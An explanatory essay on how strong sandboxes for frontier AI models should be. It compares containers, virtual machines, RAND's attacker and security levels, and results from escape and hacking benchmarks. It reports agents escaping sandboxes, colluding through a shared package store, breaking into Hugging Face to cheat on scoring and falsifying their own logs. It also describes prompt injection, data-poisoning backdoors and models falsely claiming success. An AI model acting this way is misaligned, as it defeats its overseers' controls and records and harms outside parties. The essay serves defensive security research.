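# Whether sandboxes for frontier AI models should be designed against a nation-state-level attacker

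## What sandboxes for AI models do, and the question of how strong to make them

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run software they do not trust. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the usual definition from computer security, which is that a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and its access to resources. AI researchers also use the word for simulators and for product trials supervised by a regulator, but the question of how strong to make a sandbox mostly concerns the computer-security kind.

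AI developers need that kind because current models do more than write text. A developer gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model works through a task as an *agent*. It writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. Usually nobody checks each command before it runs.

The model itself normally stays outside the sandbox, and only its commands run inside. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a testing program called Inspect, and UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this setup. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in each command the model asks for. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, sit on other machines. An *escape* here means that the model defeats a barrier and its commands reach something the developer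 meant to keep from them, whether or not the model copies itself anywhere.

### Why developers need them

Some of the reasons for sandboxing AI models are ordinary. UK AISI's Inspect manual, *Sandboxing*, mentions tools that run arbitrary code, tests that each need their own files, and hacking exercises that need a small network of target machines. When UK AISI released its toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern.

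An agent can also be hijacked. It reads web pages, files and program output, any of which can contain text that steers its next step, an attack called prompt injection. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a guide for the university's own programmers, says there is no reliable way to guarantee an agent will never fall for it. A programmer's computer usually holds passwords and keys to other systems, so the guide advises reducing what the agent can reach before anything goes wrong.

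The model may also choose a harmful action without any outsider's help. Developers try to prevent this through *alignment*, training meant to make a model act as its makers intend. But Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do something dangerous if nothing around it limits what it can do, while hijacking a model achieves nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action. Much of that literature therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, however well aligned it is thought to be.

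Sandboxes matter most during tests of hacking ability. Before releasing a model, OpenAI uses a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. To see the most the model can do, the company runs these tests without the classifiers (filter programs) that block dangerous hacking work in its commercial products. The model is therefore told to attack something while one of the usual safeguards is off. OpenAI later found that restoring ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Without these product safeguards, the company has to rely mostly on the sandbox to prevent such attacks.

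### The parts of an ordinary sandbox

UK AISI sorts the restrictions into tooling, host and network. Tooling restrictions are the simplest, since a model without a command line cannot run commands. But most useful work needs a command line, and then the host and network restrictions matter.

The *host* is the machine on which everything runs. The core of its operating system, the *kernel*, controls memory, files and devices for every program on the machine. Whoever controls the kernel controls the host, along with any passwords stored there and any other experiments sharing the machine.

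A *container* separates a program from the other programs on the host and from the host's files. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), published by the United States standards institute, describes the technology. Each container gets its own view of the operating system, in which the program can see and affect only itself. It starts from an *image*, a bundle of the files the program needs, and relies on the host's kernel for everything else. Containers take few resources to create, and operators destroy and replace them instead of repairing them, which suits a developer who runs the same test thousands of times. Their weakness is that all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program in any of them reach the host.

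A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The program that runs it, the *hypervisor*, isolates it from the host with help from the processor's hardware. An agent that takes over the kernel from inside a virtual machine controls only that machine's kernel, and must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The Cambridge guide calls this a materially stronger boundary than a container's, and prefers virtual machines for that reason. But according to *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of both technologies, every existing version of either exposes more of the underlying software and hardware than it needs to.

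Developers often put containers inside virtual machines. At OpenAI in mid-2026, each test run had its own container within a parent virtual machine.

*Network rules* separate the sandbox from other computers, both the developer's own and those on the internet. The cautious approach is to block everything and then allow named destinations one at a time. At Cambridge, each project keeps its list of allowed destinations in a file beside the code, so that a colleague sees every addition. OpenAI managed the network boundary separately from the container. This makes sense because an agent that gets out of its container should not thereby be able to rewrite the rules on where it may connect.

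Finally, a sandbox may contact *supporting services* that the work depends on. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that normally come from public websites. To keep its containers from contacting those websites directly, OpenAI ran an internal store of packages using a commercial product called Artifactory. For some runs it added a centrally controlled web cache through which a model could read internet pages. These services stand between the sandbox and the outside world and have connections that it lacks, so they are a possible way out of the sandbox.

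### Two ways to fail and two ways to protect

A *zero-day* is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. No fix exists when an attacker uses it, so installing updates promptly does not help. As a rough guide to price, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, or about $27,600 each, according to Rashidi.

A *misconfiguration* is a protection set up wrongly, so that it does not do what its owners believe it does, even though the software itself may be flawless. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The test machine had a wrongly configured control interface for containers, and the model found it and used it to read protected files.

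*Defense in depth* means using several independent protections, so that the failure of one does not give an attacker access. The protections need to be independent because two doors that open with the same key are not much better than one. OpenAI likewise says that computer security should require an attacker to get past the whole set of controls, and should not treat any single control as fully robust.

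An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. This is stricter than having no internet access. A machine that can reach only an internal server has no air gap if that server is connected to the outside.

### Why a sandbox needs a design attacker

To decide how much protection is enough, engineers need a *design attacker*, an attacker of stated skill, resources and access that they build the defence to withstand.

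Locked doors are the simplest example. Under BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a British standard for doors, shutters, fences and similar barriers, testers attack a product with a fixed kit of tools and time how long it holds. The product then gets a grade such as C5. The letter, from A to H, stands for the tool kit and the number of attackers, which is one for A to E and two for F to H. The number, from 1 to 20, is the minutes of delay. A C5 door has therefore held for at least five minutes against one person with the C kit, which BRE Global associates with commercial premises. The test doesn't cover attacks with explosives, vehicles or chemicals. Buyers can also use the grades to plan layers of barriers. BRE Global thinks two F5 barriers are more likely than a single F10 to provide ten minutes of delay against the F kit.

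A security grade is meaningful only in relation to a particular kind of attacker. The US Navy's page on security cabinets lists a type called Class 6, which resists 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, the sort a spy would attempt, but has no forced-entry requirement. The rating therefore gives no assurance against someone with a crowbar.

In computer security, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rates attacks on tamper-resistant devices by the time they take, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity. For AI sandboxes, Marchand and colleagues defined an attacker before building SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape tasks. Their attacker is an agent that already has a command line inside a container, usually with full administrator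 rights there. It knows that its goal is to escape, and it faces no monitoring. Attacks on the hypervisor are out of scope. If a container withstood all 18 tasks, that would be evidence of its security against that attacker only.

A team that never names the attacker it is designing against ends up guarding against whatever its members were worried about when they chose the controls. OpenAI says the controls it had before July 2026 balanced security and utility based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". That month, agents being tested got past those controls and reached the internet.

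### How strong an attacker? The main answers

The *nation-state-level attacker* is at the top of the range, with the skill and resources of a leading state's hacking organisation. Attackers at this level are usually defined using five-step scales that RAND, an American research institute, made for protecting model weights from theft, not for sandboxes. Should a developer assume an attacker of that strength inside its test environment?

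Some would assume a nation-state-level attacker for every frontier model, meaning every model among the most capable of its day. Underestimating a model could let it escape and harm outsiders who never agreed to the test, and nobody knows how skilled a new model is until after it has been running somewhere. OpenAI's conclusions lean this way, though they don't mention states. OpenAI holds that one should assume models may find new flaws, exploit them, raise their own privileges and attack the controls themselves. The obvious objection is that sandboxes this strong may not be feasible. The essay *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that AI companies are a long way from security that could withstand a state. A sandbox tight enough to do so might also block the packages and web pages that the research needs.

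A narrower policy applies the worst-case assumption only to the most dangerous models or tasks. OpenAI's plan after July takes this approach, with a higher baseline for all research and extra safeguards for high-risk runs. This concentrates the money and inconvenience where the possible harm is greatest, but it requires sorting the runs correctly in advance, which is difficult. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent tried to break into the package store during a training exercise about filling in a spreadsheet, a task few people would have classified as dangerous.

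UK AISI's position is that the more capable the model and the higher the stakes of the test, the more secure the sandbox needs to be, with senior staff and technical leads deciding case by case. BRE's *Assuring protection against forced entry* gives door buyers similar advice, recommending a standard "appropriate and proportionate to the threats and risks identified". But models' abilities change faster than burglars' do. When Marchand and colleagues first ran SandboxEscapeBench, no model solved any task in the two hardest of its five grades. Within two months of publication, several stronger models had come out, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the public version of the test. A developer who matches the sandbox to a model's measured abilities therefore needs a measurement from the current month, and should probably add a safety margin.

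The remaining answer is to put the effort elsewhere, because most failures don't require great skill. The easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, which a security professional would solve in under half an hour, copy common real-world misconfigurations, and large models reliably escaped through them. The team building the test made similar mistakes and found four ways out that it had not intended, two of them through default login details that nobody had changed. Rashidi found that the research has a similar gap, since every enforcement mechanism in the survey depends on the rules being written honestly and none deals with mistakes in them. Alarms also don't help much if people ignore them. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, quotes an AI company's admission that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Door locks have a similar limit,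 and BHMA (2010), the American trade body for door hardware, warns in one of its standards that a lock may be "evaded by entry elsewhere on the property".

This last view is partly compatible with the first. A very strong attacker also looks for simple mistakes, and OpenAI expects groups of agents to find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, so anyone who designs against a state has to fix the simple mistakes as well. The two views disagree about what to fix first and where to spend money, specifically whether a developer that still leaves default passwords in place gains anything yet from defenses built to stop a state.

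## Specifying the attacker: what "nation-state-level" means, and how a model inside differs from a state outside

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the scales behind the term "nation-state-level". RAND wrote them with thieves in mind, so they need some adjustment to fit a sandbox.

### The five levels of attacker

RAND sorts hacking operations into five levels of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions in full. The table condenses them.

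| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access. Insiders have much less expertise and money but significant access |
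| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each level describes a single operation. An intelligence agency that could mount an OC5 operation will use far less against most of its targets. The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation are defined to include specialists in recruiting informants and in physical operations, as well as hackers.

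"Nation-state-level" could mean either of RAND's top two levels, OC4 or OC5. An OC5 operation has ten times as many people as an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but RAND reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those states care about most. A developer that promises to withstand "a state" should say which level it means.

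The budgets probably understate what a state can do. In RAND's example, someone estimates that a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An agency that already owns such a flaw can reuse it for very little.

### What the matching defences promise

Each attacker has a *security level* of the same number, SL1 to SL5, with a list of measures meant to stop that attacker. The lists are cumulative. SL1 requires sensible use of commercial cloud services and passwords, and SL2 requires industry best practice everywhere. At SL3 the organisation reduces the number of people and programs that can touch the weights, and starts to defend against its own staff. At SL4 it stops trusting software alone for the most critical protections and builds them into hardware. At SL5 it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where customers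 are using the model. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

The definition of SL5 is more hedged than that of SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority ones. A system could therefore meet the definition of SL5 and still fail to stop some of the attackers it was built for. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

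These levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to attack, such as cracking passwords, bribing employees and planting devices in a building. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack would be for each level of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND placed a countermeasure in the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

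The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed a great deal about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Little public evidence exists to settle this because, as many of the national security experts told RAND, most operations of this kind never come to light. The figures of 1,000 people and $1 billion define the OC5 category and are not measurements of any particular agency.

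### The first revision of the SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level, SL5, into requirements for AI data centres. Its first revision covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It contains 43 *controls*, or individual protective measures, adapted to AI from a general catalogue published by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST is also drafting its own AI adaptations of the catalogue.

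The standard describes a network with no external connections. Within it, smaller *weight enclaves* hold the protected models. An enclave runs only tested and cryptographically signed code, and hardware caps the rate of its outgoing data. The buildings have interlocking doors, shielding against stray electromagnetic signals and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The organisation repeats staff background checks every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 for the most sensitive. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

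According to the standard, defences against states overlap substantially with defences against misaligned models, though this revision contains no measures specific to such models. The overlap is real, especially in the network controls, but it seems far from complete. Sixteen of the 43 controls concern buildings, staff and suppliers, which a model in a sandbox mostly can't touch.

In a few places the standard does treat the model as a possible attacker. One reason it gives for putting computers in shielded racks is that an advanced model could vary their electromagnetic emissions to send a covert message. It also allows models to write and run their own research experiments in "confined physical or virtual machine environments" outside the weight enclaves. These environments are sandboxes, but the standard specifies almost nothing about how strong they should be beyond requiring limited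 privileges.

### A state outside and a model inside

A state usually has to find a way in before it can take anything out. A model under test already has a working command line on the developer's machines, so its position is closer to an employee's than an intruder's. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that the risk from a misaligned model working in a government agency can be functionally indistinguishable from that posed by human staff, and that existing insider-risk programmes have not adapted.

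Unlike an employee, though, a model has no body. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, treats this as a significant difference. A state can bribe or blackmail staff, get its own candidate hired, alter chips before delivery, enter a building or tap a cable, but a model inside a sandbox can do none of these things. It might persuade a member of staff to open a connection, since people read its output. It would generally need internet access to hire or bribe strangers, and a well-sealed sandbox doesn't provide that.

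A model does have the advantage of numbers, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and each can work 24 hours a day. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as combining features of insiders and outsiders, and warns that they could overwhelm insider defences that depend on human labour. Suppose 1,200 agents each run one command a minute, or about 1.7 million commands a day. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each command and works eight hours a day, the developer needs 600 reviewers to check them all. RAND's SL3 measures include manual monitoring of sensitive interactions with the weights, which is reasonable when a few dozen people have access.

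The two attackers also draw on different information. OC5 hackers have unpublished techniques, and a state may hold many zero-days at once. A model learns mostly from public text and code, but that includes the source code of the Linux kernel and of widely used container software. If the developer also uses the model as a programming assistant, it may have read the sandbox's own code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise a related concern that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code might reveal information to employees who lack permission to see it.

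States have a reason to use zero-days sparingly, because each use risks exposing a flaw they wanted to keep for other targets. RAND's feasibility scores allow for this by estimating whether an attacker would be willing to carry out an attack as well as able to. A model may lack this reason for restraint. An agent trying to finish a test has no other operations to protect, so even in a routine training run it may immediately use a flaw that a spy agency would save for a target such as a foreign ministry.

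The biggest difference may be the attacker's goal. A thief working for a state wants to get the weights out unnoticed, whereas a model may not be trying to leave. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it. A misaligned model could also do serious damage without crossing the outer boundary. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned models among its threat actors and argues that, without safeguards, such a model would probably have ample opportunity to tamper with the training of its successor.

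In one respect a model is a much easier opponent, because a developer can record everything it does, pause it, and run it again from the same starting point. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, far more than any investigator gets from a spy. Some agents had worked out how to falsify parts of these records, so they weren't perfectly reliable. The usual warning signs of a disloyal employee, such as grievances at work, are also little help. In early 2025 RUSI thought it was even harder to know what to look for in an AI insider than in a human one.

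A developer may face both attackers at once. A state that can't get into the developer's building might try to corrupt the training data so that the model acts on the state's behalf when a trigger appears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this among the ways to steal research ideas. The model would then already be inside, and the state could supply techniques and a place to send the results.

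### Which controls carry over to a sandbox

Controls depend on what they protect as well as on the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's five attackers when they moved from protecting weights to protecting research ideas, but they had to write new security levels because weights take up terabytes and can be kept in a few guarded places, whereas someone can reveal an idea in conversation. They also added six attacks to the catalogue and suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

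Sandboxing a model is more like protecting ideas than protecting weights, because the thing that must not get out can be very small. Suppose a developer caps the outgoing data from a weight enclave so that copying a one-terabyte model would take a year. The cap would still allow about 32 kilobytes a second, enough to send out a 100-kilobyte attack program in a little over three seconds. It works well against theft of the weights, including theft by the model itself, but does almost nothing to protect outsiders from being hacked. The SL5 standard notes that the method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary.

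Many other controls work against either attacker. A network with no external connections gives both fewer routes, as does reducing the *attack surface* (all the programs and interfaces an attacker can reach), which is RAND's main theme at SL3. Buying barriers from different suppliers helps keep them independent. If changes to the network rules need approval from two people, an agent that steals one administrator's password can't make them alone. Checking a machine's basic software each time it starts makes it harder for an agent to leave something behind for the next run. Protecting logs in hardware, which RAND asks for at SL4, is perhaps more useful against a model than against a spy, since the log is the developer's best view of what the model did. Screening incoming data is also useful in a sandbox, because a web page can hijack a model there as easily as anywhere else. According to the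 standard, however, the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Other controls have little effect on a model. Interlocking doors don't slow it down, because it doesn't need to follow an employee into a building. Soundproof walls, armoured cable ducts, inspections for counterfeit parts and bodyguards for executives don't slow it down either. Background checks help only to the extent that a dishonest employee might cooperate with the model. A developer may still need all of these controls, because a state could try to steal the model being tested. But their cost is part of protecting the weights, since they don't make the sandbox stronger.

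Lists of approved software are among the strongest protections for a weight enclave, which needs to run only a few known programs. A sandbox exists to run code that nobody has approved, so the standard exempts its confined environments from the requirement to use such lists. Those environments must rely on confinement for protection instead.

A sandbox also needs some things that the weight-security frameworks mostly leave out:

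- **Separation between copies.** RAND's attackers are people who can already talk to each other. Agents are supposed to work alone, and a developer has to enforce that. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another got in touch through a package store they all used.
- **Protection for things inside the boundary.** RAND's report is limited to theft, and leaves aside the protection of a model against tampering. In a sandbox the test's scoring program, the logs and any later model's training all need protection from the agent.
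- **A fast way to stop.** The standard's intruder alarms call for a response within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the sensitive material is stored. That suits guards dealing with a burglar. In five minutes, 1,200 agents running one command a minute would run 6,000 commands, so a computer has to be able to halt them without waiting for a person.
- **Limits on what the supporting services will do.** As possible ways out, the package store and web cache need the same scrutiny as the container.

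Security specialists seem to regard this as unfinished work. Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities, and the study of attacks by AI systems on the infrastructure that runs them came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the report's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest the report discloses.

### Comparing the labour

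Counting agents may not be a reliable way to place a group of them on RAND's scale. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation concentrated on the seven days from 7 to 13 July. If all 1,200 had worked on all seven days, the total would be 8,400 agent-days.

An OC5 operation has 1,000 people for "years". If that means two years of 230 working days each, the total is 460,000 person-days, about 55 times the agents' total. An OC4 operation has 100 people for one year, or 23,000 person-days, which is less than three times the agents' total. By this measure, the agents were much closer to an ordinary state operation than to a top-priority one.

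But an agent-day and a person-day are different amounts of work. Agents can work around the clock, so one agent-day contains three eight-hour shifts, which alone lowers the ratio from 55 to about 18. If an agent also works six times as fast as a person, the ratio falls to about three. The two sides would be equal if an agent did 55 person-days of work per day. How much an agent does in a day depends on the task. It can read a thousand pages of source code far faster than a person can, but it gains much less when both have to wait for the same slow program to finish.

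Other corrections go the opposite way. The figure of 8,400 is a maximum, because the message board started only on the evening of 8 July, many agents joined later, and a large number stopped early on 12 July. Copies of one model are also likely to think of the same things, and one agent acting as coordinator complained of too much duplicated effort. A thousand people from several professions should have a wider range of ideas, and some of them know techniques that a less expert group would not find however much extra time it had. But the agents pooled their results and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so the extra copies did more than repeat each other's work.

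The developer also decides how many agents to run. OpenAI's experiments that week launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the message board. Running 10,000 agents for 46 days would match the 460,000 days of the OC5 operation. *AI Integrity* describes a similar shift among human attackers, in which AI tools could let many moderately skilled people pose threats that once required a state's resources. How far numbers can make up for skill depends on how much of the work can be split up. Searching a large program for flaws divides well among many agents, but a thousand more copies may not help get a message across an air gap.

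### Choosing skill, resources and access separately

In RAND's scale, skill, resources and access mostly rise together, and each level includes the capabilities of those below it. This is a fair simplification for human organisations, since an agency that can afford the best hackers can generally also afford informants and burglars, but it fits insiders badly. RAND put insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although some of the measures differ.

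A model fits the scale worse than a human insider does. It could be as good as a state's hackers at finding software flaws and have as much labour as its developer chooses to pay for, yet be unable to act physically. A designer who specifies only "OC5" will get a long list of requirements for the building and none for keeping the agents apart. One who specifies OC3, on the grounds that a model is an insider, will assume an attacker with good access but limited expertise, which may underestimate the model's expertise.

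It's better to specify the attacker's skill, resources and access separately. The designer has to decide whether the model is skilled enough to find and use zero-days, and in which kinds of software. If it is, no single barrier is safe to rely on. Resources include the number of copies of the model, how long they run and whether they can share what they learn. Access covers the privileges an agent starts with, the services and passwords it can reach, what it knows about the sandbox, and which people it can talk to. SandboxEscapeBench defines the attacker's access precisely but lets skill vary with the model under test.

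For a test of a frontier model's hacking ability, a cautious specification might assume that the model is as skilled as a state at finding software flaws, and that all the copies the developer plans to run share their results. It would include every digital service those copies can contact, and leave out physical access and bribery. None of RAND's five levels matches this attacker. If the developer has reason to think that someone has tampered with the model, the specification should also include an outside accomplice.

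The developer controls two of these quantities directly. It can weaken the attacker within a day by running fewer agents or removing their access to a service. The attacker's skill comes with the model, and the developer has to estimate it.

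## Estimating how skilled the model is

SandboxEscapeBench is the most direct public test of whether a model can break out of a sandbox. Marchand and colleagues from UK AISI and the University of Oxford published it in March 2026. Other tests, mostly newer, measure related skills, such as finding unknown flaws in software and taking over a company's network.

### Escaping from a container

An escape test is dangerous if the model passes it, so Marchand and colleagues put each container inside a virtual machine and hid a short piece of text, the *flag*, among the virtual machine's files. A model that breaks out of the container can read the flag but is still inside the virtual machine. A run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact text. This matters because some models falsely claim success, as DeepSeek-R1 did in 87% of its failed runs.

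Each of the 18 tasks contains a planted weakness. In eight, it is a misconfiguration, such as giving a container control of the program that starts other containers. The other ten use documented software flaws dating from 2016 to 2024. Four weaknesses are in the software that manages containers across many machines, eight are in the software that runs a single container or in its settings, and six involve the kernel. An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, from under ten minutes to an hour or two. Two other experts graded them independently and never differed from the first by more than two points.

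The original study gave nine models five attempts at each task. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, and many cost about a dollar. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding in about half of their attempts. They almost always solved the six tasks in grades 1 and 2, succeeded 40% of the time on the seven in grade 3, and never solved the five harder ones. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its attempts and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

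Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This trend is an average over many different weaknesses, and a single task can behave quite differently. On one task, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that a model needs to do some minimum amount of work to have any chance of success. When Marchand and colleagues told the models which weakness to look for, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many of the hard tasks, while GPT-5 hardly improved.

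The revised paper adds newer models, with budgets of 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 it crashed its sandbox while attacking it. Marchand and colleagues counted crashes as failures because a crash would normally alert the operators and end the agent's access. That is reasonable, but it makes the failures weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview knew how to escape.

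The main limit of SandboxEscapeBench is that it tests only weaknesses that were already known or planted. UK AISI notes in its summary of the original results, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, that every successful breakout used a publicly known flaw. A developer that configures its containers correctly and installs updates promptly should have none of these 18 weaknesses, so a model would have to find a previously unknown flaw to escape its sandbox.

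### Finding unknown flaws

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, describes Sandbox Bench, an internal test on software resembling parts of OpenAI's own sandboxes. Its 22 targets are runtimes, which execute code; parsers, which read files; and proxies, which pass on network traffic. All but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. GPT-6 Astra broke into ten of the targets, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one.

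Astra's ten successes were not full escapes, because OpenAI doesn't rely on these components alone. Its runtimes, for example, sit inside containers and hardened virtual machines. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies. The proxy result is arguably the most worrying, because an agent that controls a proxy might not need to attack the host. However, three proxies are too few to give a reliable success rate.

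OpenAI's staff also had Astra attack hardened versions of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra could use up to 64 subagents (copies working under its direction), the targets' source code and the web. The experts watched for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working *exploit* (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) that escaped the browser's built-in sandbox and could run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public release. In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

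The kernel result is relevant to containers because they share the host's kernel. It doesn't show whether Astra could escape a well-built container, since containers usually block some of the kernel functions that an ordinary user can call. These expert-led tests also did not include a hypervisor.

Irregular, a security company that OpenAI gave access to Astra, got more mixed results. The main test in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is FrontierCyber, which uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date phone. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group and had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular had also switched off the browser's own sandbox, so the browser exploit would not have been enough to take over an ordinary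 user's computer.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's success against a hardened browser. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI gave Astra dozens of subagents and a total of 41 hours. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can sometimes succeed, while Irregular's broader sample suggests that it doesn't yet do so routinely.

Astra had the source code in OpenAI's tests, which a real attacker often lacks, but having it probably makes less difference than it once did. In SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts. It found the phone flaw in Irregular's test in a similar way. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on keeping its sandbox's code secret.

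Other tests give the model a known flaw and require a working exploit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one. OpenAI built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on that version. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. On ExploitGym, which has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze.

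AI systems were already finding some zero-days before Astra. Marchand and colleagues mention the 2025 paper on CyberGym, a test built on 1,507 past flaws in open-source projects. The agents tested succeeded in only 20% of single attempts, but they also found 34 zero-days. In 2026, models began finding and exploiting flaws in products whose makers spend heavily on security.

### Taking over a network

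An agent that escapes a sandbox may end up on the developer's internal network with few privileges. UK AISI tests what a model can do from such a position using *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten.

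UK AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to break into the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research and obtain the administrator's password data for the research section. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND assumes that an OC2 attacker, a lone professional, has a budget of $10,000, which would pay for about 59 runs at that price.

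The models went beyond repeating known attacks by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

A misconfigured router did give them an unintended advantage. It let them pretend to be inside the network and reach its protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore better evidence of skill at moving through a network than at getting into one. Skill at moving through a network may matter more for a sandbox, since an agent that escapes is often already behind the developer's outer defences.

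### The Critical threshold and RAND's levels

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, with no help from people, it can find zero-days of every degree of severity in many well-protected systems that society depends on, and turn them into working exploits. It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

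OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) explains that a model reaches the High threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or can meaningfully help people with complex and stealthy intrusions. The Critical threshold is higher because it also requires greater range and independence.

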